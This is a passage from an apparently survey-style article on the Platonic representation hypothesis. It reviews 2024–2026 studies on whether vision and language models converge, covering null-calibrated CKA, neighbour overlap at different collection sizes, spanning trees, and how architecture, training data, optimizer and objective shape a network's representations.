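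Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, found a gap in the theorem. If a positive pair always consists of two views of the same state, training never connects one state with another, so nothing determines which states should lie close together. Any arrangement that satisfies the extra term is then optimal, and two optimal networks can differ as much as that term permits. With 60 states and eight-dimensional representations, the optimal solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and rotations of a single solution account for only 28 of those dimensions.

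The theorem still holds if positive pairs connect different but related states in a way that leaves only one solution, but the caption experiments don't meet its assumptions. A caption describes only part of a photograph, as Balestriero and LeCun note. Li does not dispute their measurements, which remain evidence that some choices of positive pairs produce better alignment than others.

### Shared attributes as the source of agreement

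Bangachev and colleagues look for the source of agreement in the inputs. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents an input approximately as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. A photograph of a dog on a beach might combine directions for dogs, sand and the outdoors. Their model of a representation is

f(x) = A (Z(x) ⊙ M(x)) + noise

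Z(x) is a list of zeros and ones that marks which few attributes the input has, and it is the same for every network. M(x) lists the strength that a particular network gives to each attribute. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the network's directions.

The dot product of two inputs is then mainly a sum over the attributes they share, plus two smaller terms that come from noise and from directions that are not quite perpendicular. If both terms are small, inputs that share many attributes will be close in any network, so an input will have largely the same neighbours in different networks. The overall layout can still differ, because each network has its own strengths and directions for the attributes. This would explain why Huh and colleagues found a clearer trend with neighbour overlap than with CKA.

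The group tested the model on 30 sets of representations from text, image, multimodal and language models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many rarely active features, and calculated neighbour overlap from these features instead of the raw activations. This usually raised the overlap, especially between modalities, but lowered it for a few pairs of models, most of them within one modality. Subtracting each model's average representation raised the overlap for every pair.

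To study noise, they used common English words. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and the loss of agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency. Estimation errors normally shrink at that rate as the number of samples grows. The trend remained when they considered only single-token words, or only words of one part of speech.

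These results give limited support to the claim that networks share attribute-like features. The networks tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders have known flaws, such as features that respond to several unrelated properties. The theoretical model also assumes that networks share attributes, so it explains why such networks would agree on neighbours, but not why independently trained networks would learn the same attributes.

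### Does agreement show that models track one reality?

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that convergence, even if it occurs, would not show that networks represent the structure of reality. Engineers call any internal encoding a representation, but philosophers usually also require that it be about something and be able to misrepresent it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem illustrates the difficulty of determining what an internal state represents. A state might become active when a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Its correlations with the world fit both descriptions. Comparing kernels doesn't help, because a kernel contains only similarities between activations, and the kernels of two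 networks that misrepresented the same horses as dogs would agree on those horses.

The objection applies to the strong reading of the hypothesis, which the reference to convergent realism encourages. Landau and Keren also describe a more modest reading, on which different models converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading leaves open what that structure is. Parts of the 2024 paper fit it well. Huh and colleagues define their target as a joint distribution over events, and they allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. They suggest that this may be closer to Plato's intent, since some scholars think his allegory rejects the notion of a true state of the world.

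The modest reading avoids the objection because it is a weaker claim. It is also the version the PMI derivation addresses, and experiments can provide evidence against it, for instance by showing that agreement stops growing or comes only from shared training data.

Defending the strong reading would require evidence about how networks use their representations. Many philosophers think that what a state represents depends on its function in the system. Nicholas Shea's version of this view allows functions to arise through learning as well as evolution, so it could apply to neural networks. Landau and Keren therefore suggest studying what role particular activations play when a model performs a task, and which later components depend on them. A similarity score between two layers cannot provide this evidence, because it ignores how the networks use those layers' activations.

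## Does the evidence for growing convergence survive closer checks?

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, different networks have similar representations and become more similar as they become more capable. A high similarity score between two networks supports only the first claim. To support the second, scores must rise with capability, and the rise must not come from something else that changes with it. For example, more capable networks usually have wider layers and more of them, which could raise the scores. In 2026, four groups of researchers re-examined the 2024 results on images and text to find out how much of the rise comes from such side effects and how much depends on the similarity measure. They reached different conclusions, partly because they looked for different kinds of agreement.

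### What unrelated networks score

Two networks with nothing in common can score well above zero, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows. Suppose two networks each produce random activations in d units for n inputs. Each entry of XᵀY is then a sum of n random products, which average zero but typically differ from zero by about √n. Linear CKA squares the entries before adding them up, so they can't cancel, and the d² entries add up to about nd². In XᵀX the d diagonal entries are about n and the others about √n, so its squared norm is about dn² + d²n. Dividing gives

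chance level of linear CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

This is close to d/n when there are many more inputs than units. The 2024 experiment used 1,024 inputs, so two unrelated layers of 1,024 units would score about 0.5, and two unrelated layers of 8,192 units, the width of the largest LLaMA language model in the experiment, would score about 0.89. The activations of trained networks vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still grows with width. A raw CKA score can therefore rise with skill because the better models are wider.

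The paper proves that the problem remains even when two networks share part of their signal: their linear CKA on a fixed set of inputs still approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so both kernels approach the same matrix whatever the networks have learned. The researchers also compared trained image models that differed in width but not in training method or data. With the number of images fixed, the score needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

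Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1), because each input's k neighbours come from the other n − 1 inputs. In the 2024 experiment this was about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width.

Searching for the best pair of layers raises scores further. If one network has 12 layers and the other 40, the reported score is the highest of 480. Some scores are higher by chance, so the highest exceeds the average even when the networks are unrelated. This excess grows slowly with the number of pairs, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of that number, but it adds to the effect of width. In a simulation with random activations, the highest CKA score was systematically higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

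### Null calibration

Null calibration estimates the chance level from the data instead of from a formula. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairs of images and captions.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the score 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles this is the 191st of 201 scores.
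4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

After calibration, identical representations still score 1, and unrelated ones score above zero at most 5% of the time. Suppose a pair of wide layers has a CKA of 0.40 and the threshold is 0.30. The calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. If the same layers have a neighbour overlap of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, calibration lowers the overlap only to 0.14. The 5% limit holds only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several photographs of one building, the shuffling has to take the groups into account.

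When researchers report the highest score over all layer pairs, they have to run the same search on the shuffled scores. They apply each shuffle to every layer of the network at once, recompute the scores for all layer pairs, and keep the highest. They then set the threshold from these highest scores. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result leaves some of the inflation in place.

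The group then repeated the 2024 experiment on its original images and captions, using 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's skill rank.

| Measure | Correlation with skill, raw | Correlation with skill, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
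| Procrustes (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removes about half of the correlation for linear CKA and Procrustes and all of it for unbiased CKA, which already corrects for the number of inputs. Neighbour overlap hardly changes. CKA with a very local RBF kernel shows no alignment after calibration, so distances between nearby inputs also differ across networks. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that capable networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker claim.

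After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the results do not show that the networks are unrelated. The disputed claim is that CKA grows with skill. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive. The 204 pairs also reuse a small set of language models from three families, so they provide far fewer than 204 independent observations. Comparisons of video models with language models gave similar results. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose clearly with language skill, but only for the two largest video models.

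### Ten neighbours among a thousand or among millions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the surviving agreement is local at all. In a collection of 1,024 items, an input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection and may not be very similar to the input. The nearest item to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, and a vision model and a language model may agree on it only because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer match even though both choices are reasonable.

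The group kept the 1,024 original inputs as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, first a million Wikipedia images with captions and then 15 million from the web. They removed near-duplicate images and repeated captions because these would produce easy matches. Neighbours were closer in the larger collections. In the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 (1 means identical) when the collection grew to a million.

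The overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell sharply as the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. The lower scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million at that size, but Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When k was 1% of the collection, or 150,000 neighbours among 15 million, the overlap stayed about the same as the collection grew. They conclude that the shared structure is coarse, something like broad categories.

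They ruled out several other explanations. The fall persisted when they searched for the best layers again at each size and when they used larger models or models from other families. It also persisted when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of almost 500 words written by a Gemini model, although these raised the overlap. Comparisons of video with text and of audio with text showed the same pattern in collections of up to 100,000 items.

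The most important control compares models of the same modality. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes kept an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 as the collection grew to a million, and two DINOv2 models kept 0.35 to 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP, which differ in training method, had less overlap, but overlap within a modality still fell by at most a factor of two, while the image-text overlap fell about fiftyfold. Neighbour overlap therefore does not have to fall sharply in a large collection.

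However, the same paper contains evidence that a fall in neighbour overlap need not mean that the representations differ more. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated images per caption. As they added images, neighbour overlap with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. The vision model's nearest neighbours were now other images of the same caption, while the language model had only one copy of that caption, so its nearest neighbours were different captions. This lowered the overlap although the overall layout had hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues call this a limitation of the protocol, because real images have many valid captions.

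*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse at least partly to scale, which changes as the collection grows. An input's ten nearest neighbours lie inside a boundary around it, and two models disagree when the second moves items across that boundary. Adding items while keeping k at ten pulls the boundary inwards, so the comparison involves ever smaller distances. Two models can therefore agree at the old scale and disagree at the new one without either model changing. In the paper's own tests, overlap also stayed nearly constant when k grew in proportion to the collection.

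This reply mostly changes the description of the result. Both groups find agreement when the comparison is coarse and little agreement when it is fine. The change of scale explains why the score falls, but pairs of models within a modality kept much of their overlap under the same change. Shi and colleagues offer an unproven conjecture that fits this contrast. As the collection grows, overlap should settle above zero if two models arrange inputs smoothly relative to each other, and fall to zero if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. If the conjecture is right, the image-text results would suggest that language models separate some captions whose images are almost indistinguishable to the vision model, or the reverse.

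### Whether the trend continues in newer models

Collection size also affects whether better language models overlap more with DINOv2. With 1,024 items and k = 10, they did, as in 2024. With a million items, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned at k = 10,000, which is again 1% of the collection. The increase reported in 2024 was therefore in coarse agreement.

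The group then checked whether coarse agreement was still rising in newer language models. They fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the 2024 study to predict a model's overlap with DINOv2 from its benchmark score, then applied it to 36 newer models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They measured the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the newer models' average overlap every time, and negative for worse predictions.

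| Benchmark | What it tests | R² on the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | predicting text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | everyday common sense | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | science questions | −0.58 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, the newer models scored higher than the older ones, but their overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. Many of the newer models were further trained to follow instructions or reason step by step, which might have moved their representations away from those of vision models. When Koepke and colleagues looked only at newer models without such training, the line's predictions on these benchmarks were even worse, with R² between −1.34 and −5.11. Predictions based on calibrated CKA and RSA failed on all six benchmarks.

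These results are evidence against a simple rule that any more capable language model is more similar to vision models, but they do not show that convergence has stopped growing in general. The line fitted the original models poorly on some benchmarks, with an R² of only 0.34 on GSM8K, so a failed extrapolation from it is not very surprising. A model can also become better at school mathematics for reasons unrelated to how it represents photographs. The benchmarks closest to text prediction still partly followed the trend when the newer models were pooled. The group also used the same four sizes of DINOv2 as the vision models throughout, which may limit how high the overlap can go, and leaves scaling both sides together for later work.

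### What two models of one modality reach

Whether 0.55 is a high score between a vision model and a language model depends on how well two good models agree when they process the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues measured this ceiling with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and descriptions of increasing length written by Gemini. Two vision models from the same family reached an RSA of about 0.95, and DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 reached about 0.82. For language models from different families, agreement on the order of distances within a category was 0.94 to 0.98.

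Image-text pairs reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. Longer descriptions helped up to 100 to 250 words and then made little difference. If text models lacked only the visual details that short captions omit, multi-paragraph descriptions should have closed more of the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models both represent fine detail consistently but organise it differently. They describe the two kinds of model as having overlapping worlds, borrowing from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's *Umwelt*, the perceptual world of a species.

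The CKA and RSA results differ because CKA gives most of its weight to the largest principal components. When the group kept only the three largest components of DINOv2 and of OpenLLaMA, RSA between the two models was 0.75. With all the components, RSA fell to 0.55, but CKA changed by only 0.01 because the top three already carried 80% of its weight. The smaller components contained more than noise, since adding them made each model's distances more like those of its full representation and lowered agreement between two vision models or two language models by at most 0.02. A high CKA between an image model and a text model can therefore reflect agreement about a few large distinctions.

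Some results fit less well with the explanation that the models disagree mainly about fine detail. Within a single ImageNet category, where agreement should then be lower, image-text RSA reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling, compared with 51–58% for the whole collection. The two percentages refer to different ceilings, so they are not directly comparable, but they make it harder to attribute all the disagreement to differences within categories. A gap also remained after averaging the images in each category, with an image-text RSA of 0.79 against 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

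The ceilings also affect the calibration results, which used the short original Wikipedia captions. On those captions, even two language models from different families reached an agreement of only 0.75. Agreement was higher with generated captions for the same 1,024 images, and as the generated captions got longer, image-text RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Koepke and colleagues argue that the short captions limited how much alignment could be measured with any calibrated score. This limit affects how similar the models appear more directly than whether similarity grows with skill.

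### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis rests on a comparison between neighbour overlap, which kept its trend, and CKA, which largely lost it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the lost trend. The paper therefore compares measures with all four combinations of these properties.

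Its global counterpart to neighbour overlap compares minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links, and the minimum one has the smallest total length. An algorithm can build this tree by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups not yet connected. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For unrelated networks, the score averages about 2/n, so network width does not inflate it.

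The worked example with four inputs shows that trees and nearest neighbours capture different information. In the original layout, the shortest links are A–B and C–D, and one longer link connects the two pairs. In the stretched copy, the shortest links are A–C and B–D. Each tree can connect its pairs with either of two equally long links. Whichever links they use, the trees share two of their three links, although no input keeps its nearest neighbour. This score of 2/3 is not much higher than the average for two random trees on four inputs, which share half their links.

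To add distances, the researchers multiply each shared neighbour or link by

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

Here d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks, after the networks' distances are put on a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance for differences between them (it is unrelated to the calibration threshold). With τ = 1, a 5% difference in length reduces a link's weight only to 0.95. With τ = 0.01, which the researchers call moderate, the same difference reduces it to less than 0.01.

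After calibration, neighbour overlap and tree overlap both generally increased with model capacity across vision-language models. Both increases flattened as the measure required closer agreement about distances. On this account, networks converge on which inputs are related at both scales, but not on the distances between them. Some of the flattening is built into the measure, because the weights can only lower a score. A trend is also hard to see once nearly every shared link has a weight near zero. The flattening is therefore better evidence that models' distances do not match to within a few per cent than that they are not becoming more similar at all.

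Shi and colleagues found that comparing minimum spanning trees adds less than it appears to. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link connecting the input to the rest. In the vision-language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size. This weakens the case for growing agreement on global structure, though some global agreement remains.

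### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues trace much of the conflict to differences in the strength of the criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. Two networks that agree on all distances between inputs also agree on the order of those distances from smallest to largest. If they agree on that order, they also rank the other inputs by distance from any given input in the same way, and therefore have the same nearest neighbours. They also have the same spanning tree, but two networks can share nearest neighbours without sharing a spanning tree, and vice versa. Squaring every distance leaves the order, the neighbours and the tree unchanged but can lower CKA.

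The 2024 claim that networks approach the same kernel is the strongest in this ordering, but the evidence for it came from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest measures. Two models can pass the weak test and fail the strong one, so the studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The studies also differ in the scale of the comparison, the tolerance for error, the choice of layers and the calibration, all of which can change the outcome.

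Shi and colleagues dispute one result, arguing that calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. Calibration compares the highest real score across layer pairs with the highest shuffled score, which may come from a different pair. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.40 and the highest shuffled score is 0.10, so the calibrated score is 0.33. A larger model scores 0.50, but it has a very wide-ranging layer that reaches 0.35 when shuffled. Its calibrated score is 0.23, so the upward trend becomes a downward one. If the chance level at the layers that actually match is only 0.12, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.43.

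In the LLaMA-1 models, calibration reversed the trend of CKA with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features separately, without information about how images and captions match. The calibrated trend stayed negative when they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of the network, and used the original preprocessing. They conclude that convergence in global structure remains an open question.

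The prediction from separate models does not settle the matter, since any chance level depends on the models separately. The disagreement is about what the calibrated score should measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* requires the shuffled scores to go through every step of the real analysis. This is the right way to test whether any pair of layers matches better than chance, but it is less clearly right for comparing the similarity scores of small and large models, because the search over layer pairs can cause more to be subtracted from the larger model's score for reasons unrelated to its matching layers.

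Unbiased CKA's formula already removes most of the width effect from a single comparison, yet calibration cut its correlation with skill from 0.65 to −0.01. Most of that drop therefore probably comes from correcting for the layer search. Either the search created the trend and calibration rightly removed it, or calibration subtracted too much. Studies that fix the layers before looking at the scores avoid this problem, and the calibrated trend in Shi and colleagues' fixed-layer tests favours some growth in global similarity. Their paper dates from October 2026, and LLaMA-1 has only a few sizes, so other groups need to repeat the test on more model families.

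### Similar, and growing more similar

Little dispute remains about whether current vision and language models are similar. They agree far more than chance on broad categories and on large distinctions, and much less on fine detail or exact distances. They are also much less similar to each other than two models of the same modality are. The evidence on growth is weaker and depends on the comparison:

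| Compared property | Are image and text models similar? | Does similarity grow with language skill? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1% of inputs | Yes, well above chance | Yes in the 2024 models; it levels off in newer models on reasoning benchmarks |
| Ten nearest among a million or more | Above chance, but the overlap is about 1% or less | The trend disappears at a million inputs |
| Spanning tree | Above chance, mostly through nearest neighbours | Yes for the whole tree; not established for the other links |
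| Global layout (CKA) | Above chance after calibration | Disputed; depends on how calibration treats the layer search |

The trends in the table all come from comparisons between modalities. Within one modality, Koepke and colleagues' ceilings show that some current models are very similar, but not whether the similarity has grown with skill. The best evidence that it has grown is still the 2024 comparison of vision networks, which did not separate the effect of skill from that of training data. Separating them requires networks that differ in one respect at a time.

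## How much do architecture and training method change a network's representations?

Two networks can differ in their random starting weights, size, architecture, training data, objective, optimizer, and any training after the main run. Published models usually differ in several of these at once, so a similarity score between two of them is weak evidence about which factors matter. Most experiments that change only one factor use small networks, and the results depend on whether researchers compare nearest neighbours, distances between representations, or the networks' computations.

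### Random starting point, width and depth

Changing only the random starting weights usually changes a network's representations little. Kornblith and colleagues found that the large principal components are stable across runs. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these components, so the distances are similar across runs too. Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia-410M language models, identical except for their seeds. The fitted trend implies that neighbour overlap (k = 10) fell by only about 4% as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items. The overlap fell by more than half between pairs of pretrained vision models, which differed in more than their seeds.

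As the group widened its networks, CKA between different runs approached 1, and early layers reached this level with fewer channels than later layers. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. Some of the increase may not reflect learning, because the chance level of CKA also rises with width and the experiment predates null calibration.

When the group compared networks of different depths, the deeper network's extra layers had representations intermediate between those of the shallower network's layers. Layer 5 of a short network may therefore correspond to layer 10 of a long one. But in a plain convolutional network made too deep, with eight times the original number of layers, more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than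 halfway through the network.

### Same data, different architecture

The 2024 comparison of 78 vision networks can't isolate the effect of architecture, because its convolutional networks and vision transformers also differed in training method and data.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) controlled these factors much more tightly in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and updates an internal state at each step. They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularization, then trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, producing 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

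In one task, a network receives three streams of occasional +1 and −1 signals and has to keep reporting the latest signal on each stream. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function when their states were compared with SVCCA. The same happened in the other two tasks, and CKA gave similar results.

They then looked at how each network's state moves. A fixed point is a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged, or nearly so. The memory task has 2³ = 8 possible outputs, and the networks stored them as eight stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube. The networks also had unstable fixed points between the corners, from which the state moves towards one of the nearby corners when a new signal arrives. To compare networks, they started each one 100 times near each fixed point, recorded where the state went, and drew a graph of the transition probabilities.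 These graphs were very similar across all architectures.

The other tasks gave more mixed results. When generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, every architecture used one fixed point per frequency with an oscillation around it, though the oscillation's frequency differed slightly between architectures. When adding up one noisy stream and ignoring another, all the architectures used a line of fixed points, but the plain networks kept the running total along a single direction and the more complex gated networks spread it over many. On this task the graphs still clustered by activation function, though not strongly by architecture.

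A low similarity score between two architectures therefore doesn't show that they solve a task differently. SVCCA and CKA compare where the states lie, whereas the graph shows only which states lead to which. One network can have a bent or stretched version of another's cube and still store the same eight memories with the same transitions between them. High scores can also mislead, since SVCCA sometimes gave a higher score to an untrained and a trained network than to two trained networks.

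However, the study probably overstates how much the dynamics agree. The graphs leave out geometry by design, so they can differ in fewer ways. The study also excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total. The tasks are simple enough that there may be few ways to solve them, while a language model has far more freedom in how it solves its task.

Among language models, the main controlled comparison is between transformers and state-space models such as Mamba. A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, while a state-space model compresses them into a running state of fixed size. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the transformer Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters, and Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion. Pythia and Mamba split text into the same tokens and were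 both trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of architecture.

On about 500,000 tokens of web text, the transformers' activations varied mostly along one dominant direction, while those of the state-space models were spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid with both attention and Mamba (state-space) layers, the share of variation along the dominant direction rose after each attention layer and fell steadily over the Mamba layers that followed. Because these layers all belong to one network and were trained together, this is good evidence that attention causes the difference.

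The models agreed much more on local structure. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured neighbour overlap (k = 10) on 10,000 tokens and found it high between Pythia and Mamba at matching depths. Pythia reached this level after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of its training, and by then it was as similar to Mamba as to its own final version. The overall layout of its representations took about 25% of training to settle.

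The two models also had similar capacity. The researchers compressed each layer's activations to between 64 and 512 numbers, reconstructed them, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The size of this change followed a similar pattern across layers in both models, with a correlation of at least 0.84, although Mamba's last layer was much more sensitive. Both models used about the same number of dimensions to represent facts such as a person's occupation.

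The CKA result is less certain. CKA was low on general text but much higher when all the inputs expressed the same kind of fact. The researchers first rescaled the activations so that the transformers' dominant direction would not control the score. However, a single kind of fact supplies far fewer inputs than the 10,000 tokens of general text, and CKA's chance level is higher with fewer inputs. Rescaling raises it further by spreading the variation over more directions. Part of the gap may therefore come from sample size, which affects the neighbour result much less. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) points out that none of these scores identifies which token patterns or concepts the models share. Answering that question requires comparing individual features.

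In models of atoms and crystals, the effects of architecture are hard to separate from those of training data. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), the last layers of MACE and CHGNet, two networks that pass messages between neighbouring atoms, had a CKA above 0.8. ORB v2, which the paper describes as transformer-based, scored below 0.4 against all three message-passing models tested. But MACE and CHGNet also learned from overlapping crystal datasets with similar objectives, so architecture may not be the only cause of their similarity. The measure also matters. Shi and colleagues cite one study that found strong alignment between MACE and a later version of ORB when it averaged features over whole structures, and another that found almost no shared neighbours when it compared single atoms.

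### Same architecture, different data

The cleanest test of how training data affects representations is still Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100. The two groups had similar early layers but less similar later ones. Both groups differed much more from untrained networks than from each other, so the similarity in early layers comes from training. The two datasets contain the same kind of small photograph, so the experiment probably understates the effect of switching to very different data.

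Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite broader evidence from *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), which identifies overlap in training data and similarity of tasks as the main causes of alignment. This fits the results for Mamba and Pythia, which were trained on the same text and whose representations have similar neighbours despite their different architectures.

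### Weight decay and the optimizer

Two runs with the same architecture, data and objective can end with different distances between the representations of the same inputs, because the next layer can undo any invertible map applied to the current one. Shi and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines which map each run ends up with. This simple network compresses an input x into a representation h = Ex and reconstructs the input as Wh. Training adjusts the matrices E and W to minimise the squared error.

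Suppose that x and h are single numbers, so E and W are too, and call them e and w. Perfect reconstruction requires we = 1, which e = 1 and w = 1 satisfy, but so do e = 2 and w = 1/2. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps e² − w² at its starting value c throughout training. Substituting w = 1/e gives

e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

A run that starts with c = 1.5 ends with e² = 2, and a run that starts with c = −1.5 ends with e² = 0.5. Both reconstruct perfectly, but squared distances between the representations of inputs are four times larger in the first run. This difference doesn't affect CKA because it is only a change of scale. But with several units, the starting weights stretch each direction by a different amount, as in the stretched copy of the worked example, and CKA falls below 1. More training data can't remove this difference, because the data do not determine c.

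Weight decay makes every run end with the same stretch, because its penalty is proportional to e² + w², which for a given product of e and w is smallest when the two are the same size. Forcing W to be the transpose of E has the same effect. Starting with very small weights has nearly the same effect, because c then starts close to 0.

Shi and colleagues compared pairs of autoencoders trained on separate samples of the same data. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within preset tolerances, however much data they had. With weight decay, tied weights or small initial weights, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Ziyin and Chuang proved that weight decay destroys alignment, but in their proof the two networks receive their inputs in different forms, whereas these autoencoders receive theirs in the same form.

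The theorem predicted the behaviour of ordinary networks less well. The group trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and compared the representations just before the final linear layers. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbours, as predicted. The group had expected agreement to be unreliable without weight decay, but all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours. Small starting weights helped less than expected. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, produced more mismatch than small-step gradient descent in all eight tests. In these networks, the optimizer measurably affected distances between inputs but had little effect on which inputs were neighbours.

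Optimizers can also change how evenly a network uses its dimensions. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's update separately. Muon, which several developers now use for large models, treats the update as a matrix and gives all its directions equal strength:

- Adam: new weights = W − η × (average gradient / √average squared gradient), entry by entry
- Muon: new weights = W − η × UVᵀ, where the average gradient is UΣVᵀ

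Here η is the learning rate, and Muon drops Σ, which holds the strengths of the directions. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 11 and 22 million parameters and language models with 124 and 354 million, using the same architectures, data and training budgets for both optimizers. Muon's representations spread their variation over more directions than Adam's and kept categories farther apart at nearly every layer.

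CKA might therefore be fairly low between an Adam network and a Muon network even if they had similar neighbours, as Mamba and Pythia do. This is only a conjecture, because the spread of variation and the gap between categories are measured in each network separately and don't directly compare the two.

### Objective

Shi and colleagues also prove a result about two contrastive objectives. One is InfoNCE, whose ideal kernel is the PMI table up to a constant and a scale. The other, the spectral contrastive loss, leads to the ratio inside the PMI, without the logarithm. Both objectives therefore learn from the same relationships but record them on different scales. In the idealised model, if the squared distance between two inputs is D under InfoNCE, then under the spectral loss it approaches

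2 (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is InfoNCE's temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so every input keeps its neighbours, but the largest distance is now only about twice the smallest instead of four times. CKA stays below 1 however much data the networks have. Lowering the temperature of InfoNCE, by contrast, only rescales all the distances equally, so CKA would not change.

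Calculations in the idealised model confirmed the prediction, but only with a great deal of data. None of 96 pairs agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs after 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), but 94 did after 2³⁴ (about 17 billion). At 2⁴⁰ examples, the pairs' scaled distances still differed by the predicted amount.

Real networks disagreed much more than the theorem predicts. In networks trained on 500,000 CIFAR-5m images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral runs failed the test for sharing neighbours. Shi and colleagues looked for a curve to convert one network's distances into the other's. After they allowed for a simple rescaling and shift, the best curve removed a median of only 15% of the remaining difference, compared with 100% in the idealised case. The two objectives therefore produced different relationships between images, and the theorem's assumptions,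 such as perfect optimisation and a limited set of possible inputs, seem to matter a great deal.

The 2024 paper *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared groups of pretrained vision models and found that similarity scores between self-supervised models were more consistent from one set of images to another than scores between image classifiers or between image-text models. This result concerns how stable the scores are, not how high they are.

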